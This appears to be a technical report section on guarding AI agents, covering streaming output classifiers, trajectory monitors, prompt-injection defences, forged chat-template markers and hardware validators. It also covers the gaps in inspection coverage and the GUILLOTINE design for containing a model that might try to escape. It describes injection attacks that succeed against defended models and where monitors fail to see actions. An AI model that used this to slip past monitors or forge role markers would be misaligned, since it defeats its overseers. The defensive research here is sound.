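F5's *Content Guard* describes an experimental filter for AI traffic that, by default, overlaps consecutive windows by half their length. The filter therefore reads almost everything twice, but any passage up to half a window long appears whole in at least one window. F5 warns that too much overlap repeats work without necessarily improving the verdicts, while too little can lose context near the boundaries. The documentation gives the default window as 4,096 characters in one place and 4,096 tokens in another, but 4,096 characters of English are only about 1,000 tokens.

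Windows don't help when the relevant passages are far apart. If the letter is at the start of the text and the payment line is 5,000 tokens later, no 1,000-token window contains both. A window may also begin in the middle of an attachment, where the guard has no indication of who wrote the text. The harness can start each window with a short label, such as "hotel email, invoice, page 2", which counts towards the window's length.

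### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Most chat services show a reply as the model produces it, so a guard that checks only the finished reply cannot stop the user from reading a harmful passage. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads tokens in batches during generation, and the server stores the computation for earlier text so that each new batch needs little extra computation.

Scoring unfinished text is harder than scoring a complete reply. The training examples are labelled only as a whole, and a harmful reply may open with the same sentences as a harmless one. With ordinary training, the probe's estimate for such an opening drifts towards 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position t in proportion to

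e^(z_t / τ),

where z_t is the probe's score there, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a constant. Positions with a low score count for almost nothing, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless reply costs a great deal, which is appropriate because a single flag blocks the rest of the reply. In use, the system keeps a running average, m_t = a·z_t + (1 − a)·m_(t−1), where a is a constant between 0 and 1. One odd token is unlikely to trigger a refusal, and the server has to store only one number between tokens.

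By the time the guard raises an alarm, the user may have read the start of the harmful passage. A hold-back buffer prevents this by delaying the text. Suppose the guard checks after every 20 tokens, and the harness then releases everything except the latest 100. If the guard recognises a harmful passage of up to 100 tokens once it has read all of it, the user sees none of the passage. The first words appear after the model has written 120 tokens, which takes 2.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second, plus the time for the check. After that the text arrives at its usual speed, and the harness releases the last 100 tokens once they pass the final check.

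A larger buffer protects against longer passages but makes the user wait longer for the first words. Tool calls don't pose this problem because they have no effect until the harness runs them, so the harness can wait for the complete call.

### Compressing a long record before judging it

An agent that works for an hour leaves a record of many requests, calls and results, and each step may look harmless. The relevant evidence may be a few lines among thousands, or an early step whose effect appears much later. One remedy is a running memory, where a monitor records what seems important after each step, but it has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter.

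Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, process the whole record first. Their system has two parts, built on the same language model:

1. The compressor reads the record followed by 16 trained query tokens. Its output at those 16 positions is a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, that summarise the evidence.
2. The reader receives the full record again, with the 16 vectors added at the end, and computes the probability that the record is unsafe.

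TRACE's "compression" makes the judge's input 16 positions longer, and two models have to process the record. The vectors are meant to direct the judge's attention to the lines that matter, so TRACE doesn't solve the problem of records that are too long for the guard.

With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, the accuracies on three collections of labelled records were:

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
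|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| MAGE, which keeps a running memory | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

TRACE has a large lead on ASSEBench, but on the other two collections it leads MAGE by only about one percentage point. MAGE's own results varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, so TRACE may not be better there. The case for TRACE is stronger on long texts. In a test that lengthened the context in stages to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79 to 76 per cent, while MAGE's fell from about 78 to 55.

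When Hong and colleagues also removed the vectors, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4 to 47.9 per cent. Their design depends heavily on the vectors, but a good judge doesn't need them, since ordinary fine-tuning reached 92.4 per cent. The reader probably did badly without them because its language model is frozen and only a small final layer is trained.

TRACE evaluates a record as a whole, and Hong and colleagues leave records that are still growing to future work. TRACE is therefore better suited to reviewing finished runs than to stopping the next call. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that people cannot read the vectors, which makes a verdict harder to audit.

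### How roles become markers in one sequence

After the filter approves the letter and the invoice text, the harness adds them to the model's input, and most of the structure disappears again. The harness keeps its messages in a list, each with a role such as system, user or tool. A set of formatting rules called a chat template joins the messages into a single text with markers at the boundaries. The tokenizer then splits this text into tokens, each represented by a number. Each marker normally becomes one reserved token, whose number ordinary words never produce.

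The model receives only the sequence. The guest's request and the hotel's email each sit between their own pair of markers, but the same network processes both, so the email can cause harm in two ways. It may contain characters that the tokenizer converts into a genuine marker, making part of the email appear to come from somebody else. Even if the markers are correct, the model may follow an instruction in the email.

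StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection with attacks on databases, a problem developers largely solved by sending the command and the data separately. Its program accepts the instruction and the data as two inputs, puts reserved markers between them and deletes any text in the data that could become a marker. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can create another. For example, deleting `STOP` once from `STSTOPOP` leaves `STOP`. The filter also deletes double hash signs, which many documents use for headings, so it damages some harmless text.

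They then trained the model not to follow instructions in the data. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction to the data wherever an example included data, sometimes after a fake reply and fake markers, and trained the model to answer as if the added instruction were not there. Without the defence, an attack that imitated the real markers succeeded in 96 per cent of cases on both models they tested, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. With the defence, that attack never succeeded, and no handwritten attack succeeded in more than 2 per cent of cases. The quality of the answers hardly changed. But attacks worded by a program that used the model's gradients to search for effective text still succeeded in 58 per cent of cases on the defended Llama and 56 per cent on the defended Mistral.

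Protection against forged markers depends on the tokenizer's settings. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, show that the text of a marker can reach the model either as the reserved token or as several ordinary ones, although both look the same in a log. Whoever runs the server controls which one the model receives. Encoding forged markers as ordinary tokens reduced the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families, and by 8 on the fourth. The usual setting for this covers only tokens that the configuration declares special, so it missed the markers around tool results in 33 of the 67 configurations in the study.

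A company that runs its own model can test for this gap by tokenizing untrusted text separately and rejecting it if the result contains any token ID reserved for a marker. This check is deterministic, but it doesn't address instructions written in plain words.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, tried to train larger models to resist instructions injected into untrusted data without making them worse agents. They give this data its own message role. An earlier method, SecAlign, always placed the practice injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the last instruction is often the user's real request. A SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters completed only 6.2 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with 59.8 per cent for the original model.

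Meta-SecAlign places about half of the practice injections at the beginning and uses the model's own answers as training examples. The resulting Llama model completed more of the tasks, 84.5 per cent, and successful attacks fell from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent. The rise in completed tasks is specific to this model, and its cause is unclear. The results for Qwen3.6-27B, a model from April 2026, are a better indication of what to expect. Successful attacks on it fell from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent, and completed tasks fell from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent. On another benchmark, gradient-based attacks on the Llama model still succeeded in 47.1 per cent of cases, and the paper states that prompt injection is not solved.

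Other researchers leave the model unchanged and train only the markers. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) learns a few extra tokens for this purpose, which act on the input as a whole. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, learn four that mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data. When they moved the same four tokens to the front of the input on Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks on one benchmark rose from 0.5 to 23.1 per cent, so the position matters. They compared the methods on that model:

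| Defence | What it trains | Successful attacks, SEP | Successful attacks, CyberSecEval2 | Answer quality, SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 75.0% | 38.2% | 59.0 |
| StruQ | The whole model | 0.2% | 10.9% | 52.9 |
| SecAlign | A small set of added weights | 2.7% | 5.5% | 50.5 |
| DefensiveToken | A few tokens | 2.8% | 7.3% | 57.9 |
| LTBD | Four boundary tokens | 2.0% | 7.3% | 54.9 |

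Answer quality is the percentage of harmless tasks on which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. All four defences help a great deal, but the differences between them are less certain. The CyberSecEval2 percentages are consistent with a test of only 55 cases, in which each case would change the score by 1.8 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested forged boundaries in five arrangements, and at most 0.5 per cent of these attacks succeeded. But the training data contained the same five arrangements, and they did not test the gradient-based search that had worked against StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. All four of their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

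*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says delimiters and role labels are useful engineering practices but do not create a hard security boundary. The results above support this, because even trained models sometimes follow text that the markers correctly identify as data. When Meta-SecAlign's developers tested it in agent tasks, they placed each injection in a single tool result. They did not test instructions spread over several messages, so it is unknown how the model would respond if the hotel's letter contained half of an instruction and a later email contained the rest.

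## How can a hardware circuit check a nested message?

The filters described so far are programs, so an attacker can target them as well as the agent behind them. A mail parser has to read whatever the sender put in the email, so an attachment that exploits a flaw in the parser could take over the filter. Macadam calls this a paradox in *Hardsec*, because the system that makes data safe must first take in the unsafe data. Several independent filters in a row would force an attacker to defeat each one, but the defender has to buy and run them all, and each adds delay.

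Macadam proposes moving the check into a circuit that can do very little else. A general processor runs whatever instructions it is given, so if an attacker exploits an error in a filter's software, the processor may start running the attacker's instructions instead. A circuit that steps through a fixed table of states has no instructions to replace. If the table contains a mistake, the circuit may accept a message that it should reject, but the attacker can't make it do anything outside the table.

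Careful engineering can also make software harder to exploit. Macadam objects that it is slow and expensive, and that it doesn't help if the processor has a flaw, as with the Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities. But the first copy of a purpose-built chip costs a great deal to make, and nobody can correct a mistake in its circuit afterwards.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) avoids both problems because it is a chip whose logic circuits a developer can reconfigure after manufacture. But an attacker who could reconfigure it could remove the check. Macadam therefore requires the management path to be physically separate from the message paths, so that nothing in a message can reach the reprogramming pins. His argument, which he calls hardsec, depends on this separation. Hardsec also rules out building a small general-purpose processor inside the FPGA, which engineers sometimes do because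 software is easier to write than circuits.

FPGAs have another advantage when a filter consists of several checks. In software, an attacker who takes over one check may be able to skip the next, whereas an FPGA connects its blocks with wires, and a faulty or compromised block can't rewire the others.

The argument is plausible, but Macadam supports it with reasoning rather than tests. It also concerns the safety of the filter more than the safety of whatever the filter protects. A mistake in the table could still let through a message that crashes the booking service.

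### Transform and verify

Complicated formats are hard to check in a circuit, so Macadam recommends transform and verify, an approach he credits to guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on importing data safely. Software first rewrites the data into a simple form. A circuit then checks the simple form, and software on the other side of the circuit can turn it back into the original format.

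Macadam's example is a date, which software converts to the number of days since 1 January 1970. The guest's arrival date becomes 20791, and a rule that allows only dates in 2026 and 2027 needs two comparisons:

```
software before the circuit:   04-Dec-2026  becomes  20791
circuit:                       accept n if 20454 <= n <= 21183
software after the circuit:    20791  becomes  04-Dec-2026
```

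The circuit would need the names of the months, their lengths and the rule for leap years to check a written date, but it needs none of these to check a date encoded as a number. An impossible date such as 31 November has no corresponding number.

The first program reads the hostile input, so the design has to assume that an attacker may take it over. Even then, the attacker can send the far side only a number between 20454 and 21183, which leaves little room to exploit a parser. The attacker could still send 20792, making the guest arrive a day late. The circuit ensures that the receiving program gets a well-formed date within the permitted range, but not that the first program converted the right date.

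Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a commercial product, the iX Appliance, that combines software and hardware and rebuilds files by content disarm and reconstruction. Digital Catapult's *Configured Things enables secure cross-domain data exchange, using CHERIoT for configuration management* states that following the NCSC's guidance involves bespoke hardware too expensive for many businesses. It describes a company that explored CHERI, a technology for memory safety, as a cheaper way to build the patterns in that guidance.

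### From a grammar to a circuit

A range check is enough for a date, but a circuit needs a stack to match nested brackets of more than one kind. Dahlstrom, Guzman and colleagues, in *Automatic Construction of Hardware Traffic Validators*, published in 2022, describe a process that produces such a circuit from a grammar without anyone designing it by hand:

1. A developer writes the grammar, either as rewriting rules for Bison, a widely used parser generator, or with Hammer, a library of small parsers that combine into larger ones.
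2. Bison or Hammer turns the grammar into parsing tables. Each row stands for a state of the parser and each column for a symbol, and the entry gives the next action.
3. A conversion tool writes the tables as a C array and combines them with a pushdown automaton, also in C. The automaton is the same for every grammar, and only the tables differ.
4. The developer runs this program on test messages.
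5. High-level synthesis, a tool that converts C code into a circuit, produces the hardware version. A simulator runs the circuit on the same test messages.
6. The developer loads the circuit onto the FPGA, between two network connections.

The grammars must be LALR, which means a parser can read the input from left to right without backtracking. LALR grammars can describe JSON and many network protocols.

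Any mistake in the grammar, the generator or the synthesis tool carries over into the circuit. Dahlstrom and colleagues describe parsers built with Hammer as provably correct by construction, but they check the finished circuit with test messages, which can't cover every input.

### A nested message on the stack

To illustrate the tables, Dahlstrom and colleagues use a small grammar for nested brackets. In simplified form:

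```
message : P end
P       : 'a'  or  '(' M ')'
M       : nothing  or  P
```

The letter `a` stands for a simple value. The automaton has two main operations. A shift pushes the next character onto the stack. A reduction finds the right-hand side of a rule at the top of the stack and replaces it with the rule's name. For the input `((a))`, it proceeds as follows:

| Next character | Action | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
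|---|---|---|
| `(` | Shift | `(` |
| `(` | Shift | `( (` |
| `a` | Shift, then reduce `a` to P and P to M | `( ( M` |
| `)` | Shift, then reduce `( M )` to P and P to M | `( M` |
| `)` | Shift, then reduce `( M )` to P | `P` |
| end | Accept | |

If another `)` arrived where the message should end, the table would have no action for it, and the circuit would reject the message. The real stack holds parser state numbers instead of the symbols shown here, but it grows and shrinks in the same way.

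JSON uses more of the stack for each level. When a parser with a typical JSON grammar reaches the 2 in `{"changes":{"nights":2}}`, the stack holds a brace, a name and a colon for each of the two objects. If other fields come before `changes`, the outer object takes up five entries, because the stack also holds one for the finished fields and one for the comma.

### Why the circuit has a depth limit

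The developer of a hardware circuit fixes the size of its stack before building it. Unlike a program, the circuit can't request more memory from an operating system when a message nests more deeply than expected, so it has to reject any message that would overflow the stack. Otherwise, a new entry might overwrite an old one, and the circuit would later compare a closing bracket with the wrong entry.

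Dahlstrom and colleagues gave their JSON parser a 2-kilobyte stack, which was enough for all their test messages, but they don't state a maximum depth. If each entry takes two bytes, like the values in their published tables, the stack would hold 1,024 entries. That would allow about 200 nested objects if each takes five entries, or about 340 if each takes three. It would allow about 1,000 nested arrays if each is the first element of the one around it. So the limit depends on the shape of the message, as it did for Vector's nested objects and arrays. A designer who wants one limit for all messages can add a depth counter next to the stack. The stack can also be made larger, and each further 2 kilobytes takes up two more of the FPGA's memory blocks, well under 1 per cent of the chip used in the tests.

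Some ways of writing a grammar can also fill the stack. Dahlstrom and colleagues define a series of b's as "one b, or a series followed by one b". The parser reduces after every b, so the stack stays short however long the series is. The rule "one b, or one b followed by a series" would accept the same texts, but the parser would have to keep every b on the stack until the last one arrived. With a rule like that, a flat JSON array of a few thousand numbers could overflow a stack that can hold hundreds of nested objects.

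The general automaton uses far more memory than a stack with one bit per level, because it records the parser's exact state at each point. But it works for any LALR grammar, and the developer only has to replace the tables to change grammars.

### Making the tables smaller

The parsing table for the bracket grammar has 10 rows and 9 columns, or 90 entries. In six of the rows, the parser makes the same reduction whatever comes next, so one number can replace each of those rows. Removing other repeated entries brings the total to 31.

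JSON's table is much larger, mainly because it treats every character as a separate symbol. Taylor and Pope, in *Hardware Sequence Combinators*, reduced its size in 2024 by grouping characters that the grammar always treats alike. In their example, the grammar accepts either a single lower-case letter or the word "foo". The letters f and o need their own symbols because they also occur in the word, but the ranges a to e, g to n and p to z can each become one symbol. The parser then needs 13 states instead of 34. A list with one entry for each possible byte converts characters into these symbols, so the grouping takes no extra time when the circuit runs.

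For JSON, this reduced the number of input symbols from 227 to 56 and the number of states from 346 to 175. This and the earlier savings shrank the tables from 192,020 bytes to 8,852. The finished parser used less than 2 per cent of each type of resource on a small FPGA.

A circuit that checks only the outer document accepts OpenAI's `arguments` string even if its contents aren't valid JSON. Because the circuit is small, the chip has room for a block that removes the backslashes and a second parser that checks the result. The designer has to decide in advance how many layers to support, since each one needs its own circuit or its own turn in a shared one.

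### What the grammar can require

With a grammar for all of JSON, the circuit would accept a stay of 90 nights or an object with `nights` twice. A developer can instead write a grammar for one tool, for instance:

```
call   : '{"check_in":' digit digit digit digit digit
         ',"nights":' ['1'-'9'] '}'
digit  : ['0'-'9']
```

This grammar accepts `{"check_in":20791,"nights":2}`. It rejects 90 nights, unknown fields and repeated names because no rule allows them. It also rejects harmless variations, such as a space after a colon or reordered fields, so the software in front has to repeat the transform step, this time on a whole call instead of a date, to put every call in a single canonical form. Since this form has no nesting, a finite-state machine can check it without a stack. Macadam also suggests a finite-state machine, provided only the management path can change its table.

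Software still has to look up whose booking it is.

### How fast the circuit reads

The parsers in the 2022 paper took 45 to 51 clock cycles per byte on a 1,600-byte message. At 125 million cycles a second, that is about 20 to 22 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Taylor and Pope's smaller version averaged 57 cycles per byte, or 17.5 Mbit/s. Both papers describe parsing as sequential, one byte at a time. A byte may take so many cycles partly because, as in the bracket example, a single `)` can set off several reductions, each with its own table lookups.

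Later work from the same group gives a speed of 24 Mbit/s for the JSON parser. At that speed, a 30-kilobyte tool result (240,000 bits) takes 10 milliseconds, compared with about 14 milliseconds at 17.5 Mbit/s.

Parsing, rather than the FPGA itself, makes checking a nested message slow. In *SCENIC*, Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues (2026) present an FPGA-based network card that handles 200,000 Mbit/s. At that rate, the card has roughly 65 clock cycles for a 4,178-byte packet, which they consider enough to decide how fast to send data. Those decisions don't require the card to parse nested text inside the packet. A JSON parser that takes 50 cycles per byte would need about 209,000 cycles for the same packet.

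Dahlstrom and colleagues list ways to speed up the parser, including a faster clock, wider data paths and several parsers that work on different packets. They also suggest running the full check only on packets from certain addresses. That would save time, but it would be risky for a guard, because the hotel's email reaches the agent from a server that the company trusts.

### A test between two virtual machines

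Cliche, Brock and colleagues put the parser into a working data link in *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, a paper for a 2026 conference on cyber warfare. The link is meant for cross-domain systems, which move data between networks with different levels of trust, such as a classified network and an open one.

The experiment used a chip with both an FPGA and ordinary processor cores. Two virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same processor, stood for the two networks. A hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, tied each one to particular cores. The machines exchanged data in three ways:

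- The hypervisor's own virtual switch passed messages in software and checked nothing in them.
- An Ethernet link ran through the FPGA. The machines still used the Linux operating system's network software to send and receive.
- The Secure Transfer Link used memory inside the FPGA and bypassed the network software.

On the Secure Transfer Link, a circuit called the Memory Guard identifies which core made each memory request and checks whether that core has permission. It can divert a forbidden request to a decoy area, so the request seems to succeed. A second circuit, the Data Validator, reads the message from one block of memory and runs it through the JSON parser. If the message is valid, the circuit copies it to a second block, where the other machine can read it. If the message is invalid, the circuit clears both blocks and signals that it has dropped the data.

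The FPGA ran at 100 megahertz. The test files contained random valid JSON of 1 to 1,472 bytes, nested 1 to 15 levels deep. Nesting stopped at 15 levels because deeper structures were impractical in the smallest files, not because of a limit in the circuit. Cliche and colleagues repeated each test ten times and halved the measured round-trip time.

| Comparison | JSON checking | Result |
|---|---|---|
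| Ethernet link against virtual switch | Off for both | Almost the same speed |
| Secure Transfer Link against Ethernet link | Off for both | Up to 7 times the throughput |
| Secure Transfer Link with and without checking | On, then off | At worst 28 per cent less throughput, and up to 407 microseconds more delay |

Cliche and colleagues claim in their introduction that the circuits validate transfers at up to seven times the throughput of software. Their results don't support this, because the parser was off when the link reached that figure. The gain came from avoiding the network software. With checking on, the link reached about 10 Mbit/s, but they don't report how many times faster than software that is. If the sevenfold gain and the 28 per cent loss from checking applied to the same file, the checked link would still be about five times as fast as the unchecked Ethernet link, but the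 two figures may come from files of different sizes.

The comparison included no software parser, so the experiment can't show whether the circuit checks JSON faster than a program would, although the paper asserts that hardware validation will outperform software.

The parser alone runs at 24 Mbit/s, but the rate falls to 10 Mbit/s when copying the data and signalling between the machines are included. At 10 Mbit/s, a 30-kilobyte tool result would take 24 milliseconds. It would also be about twenty times as long as the largest test file, so the link would have to carry it in pieces and keep the parser's stack between pieces. Otherwise, the circuit would reject each piece as an incomplete document.

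The paper gives the difference in delay between the two links as 2 to 3.5 nanoseconds, which must be an error because a single clock cycle at 100 megahertz lasts 10 nanoseconds. The unit should probably be milliseconds.

The experiment also measured only speed. Cliche and colleagues left invalid files out of the timing tests because the circuit stops at the first error, which would have made it look faster than it is. They report no separate test of how many invalid files the circuit caught, or of an attack on the link.

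The design only partly fits the hardsec argument. The Memory Guard recognises a virtual machine by its processor core, so it depends on the hypervisor to keep each machine on the right core. The paper also doesn't explain who can reprogram the FPGA, which matters because the FPGA shares a chip with the processors that run the untrusted software. Dahlstrom and colleagues write that any connection on their earlier stand-alone appliance can carry upgrades. To meet Macadam's condition, an operator would have to reserve one connection for upgrades and keep all messages off it.

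### Changing the format without changing the circuit

With the process above, each new grammar needs a new circuit, so the developer has to rerun the synthesis and tests and then reload the FPGA. This suits a protocol that rarely changes, but it would be awkward for an agent that gets a new tool every week.

The Binary Verdict Engine, a master's project at Delft University of Technology, instead keeps the circuit the same and runs a small program on it, called a schema program, that describes the permitted format (van der Kruk, 2025). To change the format, an operator loads another schema program, which interrupts the checking only briefly.

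The engine reads binary formats, not JSON. Many of these formats use length fields instead of closing brackets. A schema program can require a field to be equal to, larger than, or smaller than a constant, and can require a section to match the length given in an earlier field. The engine keeps these lengths on a stack because sections can contain other sections. Its tests ranged from the flat headers of internet packets to ASN.1 DER, a nested format used in website certificates.

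Van der Kruk reports that the engine's flexibility makes it slower than circuits designed for one format, and it slows down further as schema programs become more complex. The engine compares fields with constants, so it could check a limit of 14 nights but not, by itself, a rule that departure must follow arrival.

An engine that runs instructions is also closer to the general processor that Macadam wanted to avoid. Its instructions can only move through the data, check it and choose the next step, so an attacker can do less with it than with an ordinary processor. But anyone who can load a schema program controls what the engine accepts, so these programs would have to arrive by the management path too.

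### What Raise the Bar requires

In the United States, cross-domain systems that protect classified information come under Raise the Bar, a government programme. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes it as a strategy for improving the systems' design, development, assessment and use. The programme also applies to systems for sale abroad. The public description contains no requirement to use hardware, and refers readers to a library of standards on Intelink, a US government network.

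In the presentation *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, Adam (2023), a US Defense Department official, says that the actual requirements are in version 4.1 of July 2022 and that the programme updates them every year. He refers readers to Intelink for the text. He mentions FPGAs once in his slides, where he presents lower long-term costs for many weapon systems as a possible and substantial benefit of implementing a cross-domain system in hardware, rather than presenting hardware as a requirement.

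Companies that sell the equipment make firmer statements. In *How to Meet NCDSMO Requirements for Zero-Trust Hardware-enforced Security*, a notice for an online talk, Coleman, Walker and Campbell state that the latest guidance requires hardware to separate networks. Cliche and colleagues write that the NSA has formally recognised hardware as part of robust design, citing *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, a post on the website of the supplier Owl Cyber Defense. A rule about separating networks would not necessarily require hardware to parse messages, because a link that physically carries data in only one direction can separate two networks without examining the data's structure.

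British guidance now focuses less on particular equipment. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross domain as an approach to managing the risks in data flows, rather than just a single appliance between two networks. It is meant for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the guidance covers services that communicate through programming interfaces, as an agent's tools do.

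A US control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, calls for redundant and independent filters for each type of data passing between security domains. Independent filters must have different code and supporting libraries. A circuit paired with a software parser would not meet this requirement if both came from the same C program, as they do in Dahlstrom and colleagues' process, because a mistake in the shared grammar would make both accept the same bad message.

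## Where should inspection sit, and when is hardware better than software?

Hardware and software can check only the messages that reach them in a readable form. Before choosing between them, a developer therefore has to know which of an agent's actions pass through a given point and whether their content is readable there.

### What each position can read

Most inspection happens in one of three positions. A gateway between the harness and the tool servers can read the full content of every call that the developer routes through it. A check inside the harness runs whenever the harness dispatches an action, and can read the tool's name, the arguments and the session history. Programs need the kernel, the core of the operating system, for nearly everything they do outside their own memory, such as opening a file or a network connection. A monitor in the kernel can record all these operations,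 but not the contents of messages.

When the agent moves booking R-4821, the gateway can read `change_booking`, the new date and the number of nights. A check in the harness can also compare these with what the guest asked for. For this change, a kernel monitor records only that some process connected to the booking service's address. It also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same computer, so somebody has to separate those records from the agent's.

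Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, worked out how much each position covers. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for checking them. A design checks a path if actions on it pass a point where a control can evaluate them. It prevents a path if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it altogether. Some results are conditional because they depend on how a company sets up its system. Their analysis gives these counts:

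| Design | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with all tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness checks and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
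| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Inspection in the kernel covers 14 of the 15 paths, the most of any design, but reveals the least about each action. Harness checks cover the remaining path, so the two complement each other. Five of the 15 paths can't be covered by any combination of the other designs. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are gateways or run inside the harness, where they cover fewer paths.

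The table probably understates the coverage of a gateway combined with harness checks. It lists two paths as unchecked for that combination but as conditional for the gateway alone, although adding a check can't reduce coverage. The descriptions of what each design can read are also approximate. Toyoda and colleagues write that a policy engine inside the agent's process can inspect argument values but not the tool's name, yet they put Progent in this group, and Progent's rules identify tools by name.

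To test the analysis, they ran the same 15 actions under each design, using only four of the 15 paths. A script replayed the actions, so no language model took part and every run was the same. Each run began only after the control had shown it was working by refusing an action its policy forbade. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and guardscope compared this record with the control's own log, because a control can't log an action that never reached it.

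The results matched the analysis for the four paths, but ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the test, checked only 7 of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. A kernel control can intercept only the operations for which its developers have installed a hook, and ActPlane had none for the seven tool calls. The 13 paths are therefore the most a kernel control could cover, and a real product may cover far fewer.

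Of the 15 actions, the harness checks covered only those seven tool calls. On these figures, the harness checks and ActPlane together would have checked 14, but Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together.

The results for the other 11 paths rest on analysis alone. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list of paths with the help of two AI models, and there is no proof that it is complete. They also emphasise that "checked" means only that a control had the chance to decide. A guard that approves every call would get the same coverage score as a perfect one, so a company needs to measure error rates as well as coverage.

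### How encryption limits inspection

Most traffic between services uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts data between two endpoints. A filter on the cable between them can read the addresses and measure how much data passes, but it can't read a field such as `"nights":2`. To inspect the content, an operator makes the filter an endpoint, which engineers call terminating TLS. The filter decrypts each message, checks it and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. It then holds readable copies of everything that passes, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers.

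A small circuit may have no encryption of its own. *AEG* (2026), which describes software for controlling AI accelerators directly, suggests putting such a device on a protected part of the network, behind a trusted gateway that terminates TLS. A circuit that checks JSON could use the same arrangement. However, the gateway could alter a message before the circuit receives it, so the circuit would guarantee only the form of the messages it passes on.

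*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, proposes a design in which data arrives encrypted from its origin. Only the accelerator that runs the model decrypts the data, and it encrypts the results before the host computer can read them. This protects the data if an attacker controls the host, but it also prevents a monitor on the host from reading the messages, so inspection has to happen at the origin or inside the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues report that current accelerators don't fully meet their requirements and that new hardware security features take years to develop.

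Their draft also includes a control that doesn't need readable content. It physically limits outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold a model's weights (the numbers that define the model), and is meant to prevent theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail". If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabit per second (both figures are invented), copying them out would take about 93 days. A 150-byte payment call would take about a millisecond, so such a limit wouldn't stop a single harmful call.

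### Guillotine: separate cores for the model and its supervisor

A hypervisor normally runs on the same processor cores as the programs it keeps apart. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *GUILLOTINE*, propose giving it cores of its own, because they want to contain a model that studies its surroundings in order to escape. The model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. They also can't operate a network card, a disk or even a graphics processor directly. A request to any of these devices goes through the following steps:

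1. The model's software writes the request into a region of memory that both kinds of core can reach.
2. A hypervisor core receives an interrupt, a signal that makes it stop and look.
3. It examines the request and, if the request is acceptable, operates the device itself.
4. It writes the result into the shared region and interrupts the model's core.

Every input and output therefore passes through the hypervisor, which can also pause the model's cores and read or change their memory. Because the hypervisor opens the TLS connections to other computers, it could read a booking call before encrypting it. No design in guardscope both covers one machine this completely and can read the content.

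The hypervisor still needs something to judge what it reads. Mickens and colleagues leave this to a "black-box misbehavior detector" and suggest it could use existing methods, such as filtering prompts and removing harmful content from replies. They count the detector as part of the trusted base, so the design assumes it works. To judge a tool call, the detector would have to unpack the same layers as any other monitor.

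After an alarm, the design makes it easier to tighten restrictions on the model than to relax them. Seven administrators control how isolated the model is. Three of them can agree to tighten the restrictions, but relaxing them takes five. The hypervisor can tighten them on its own but can't relax them. If the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks, the system fails closed by powering down and disconnecting its cables.

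Mickens and colleagues present Guillotine as a design, without a prototype or measurements, so its overhead is unknown. It could be large, because even exchanges between the model and its graphics processors go through the hypervisor. The hypervisor is software, so the hardsec argument from the previous section applies to the wiring that separates the cores but not to the program that examines the requests. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove mathematically that this program is correct, but acknowledge that doing so would take a great deal of work.

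### flexHEG: a processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism called flexHEG, which places a "guarantee processor" between an AI chip and everything outside it, with both inside an enclosure that detects tampering. Its main purpose is to let a company or a state prove claims about how it uses its chips. For example, a developer could prove that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing without revealing anything else about the model.

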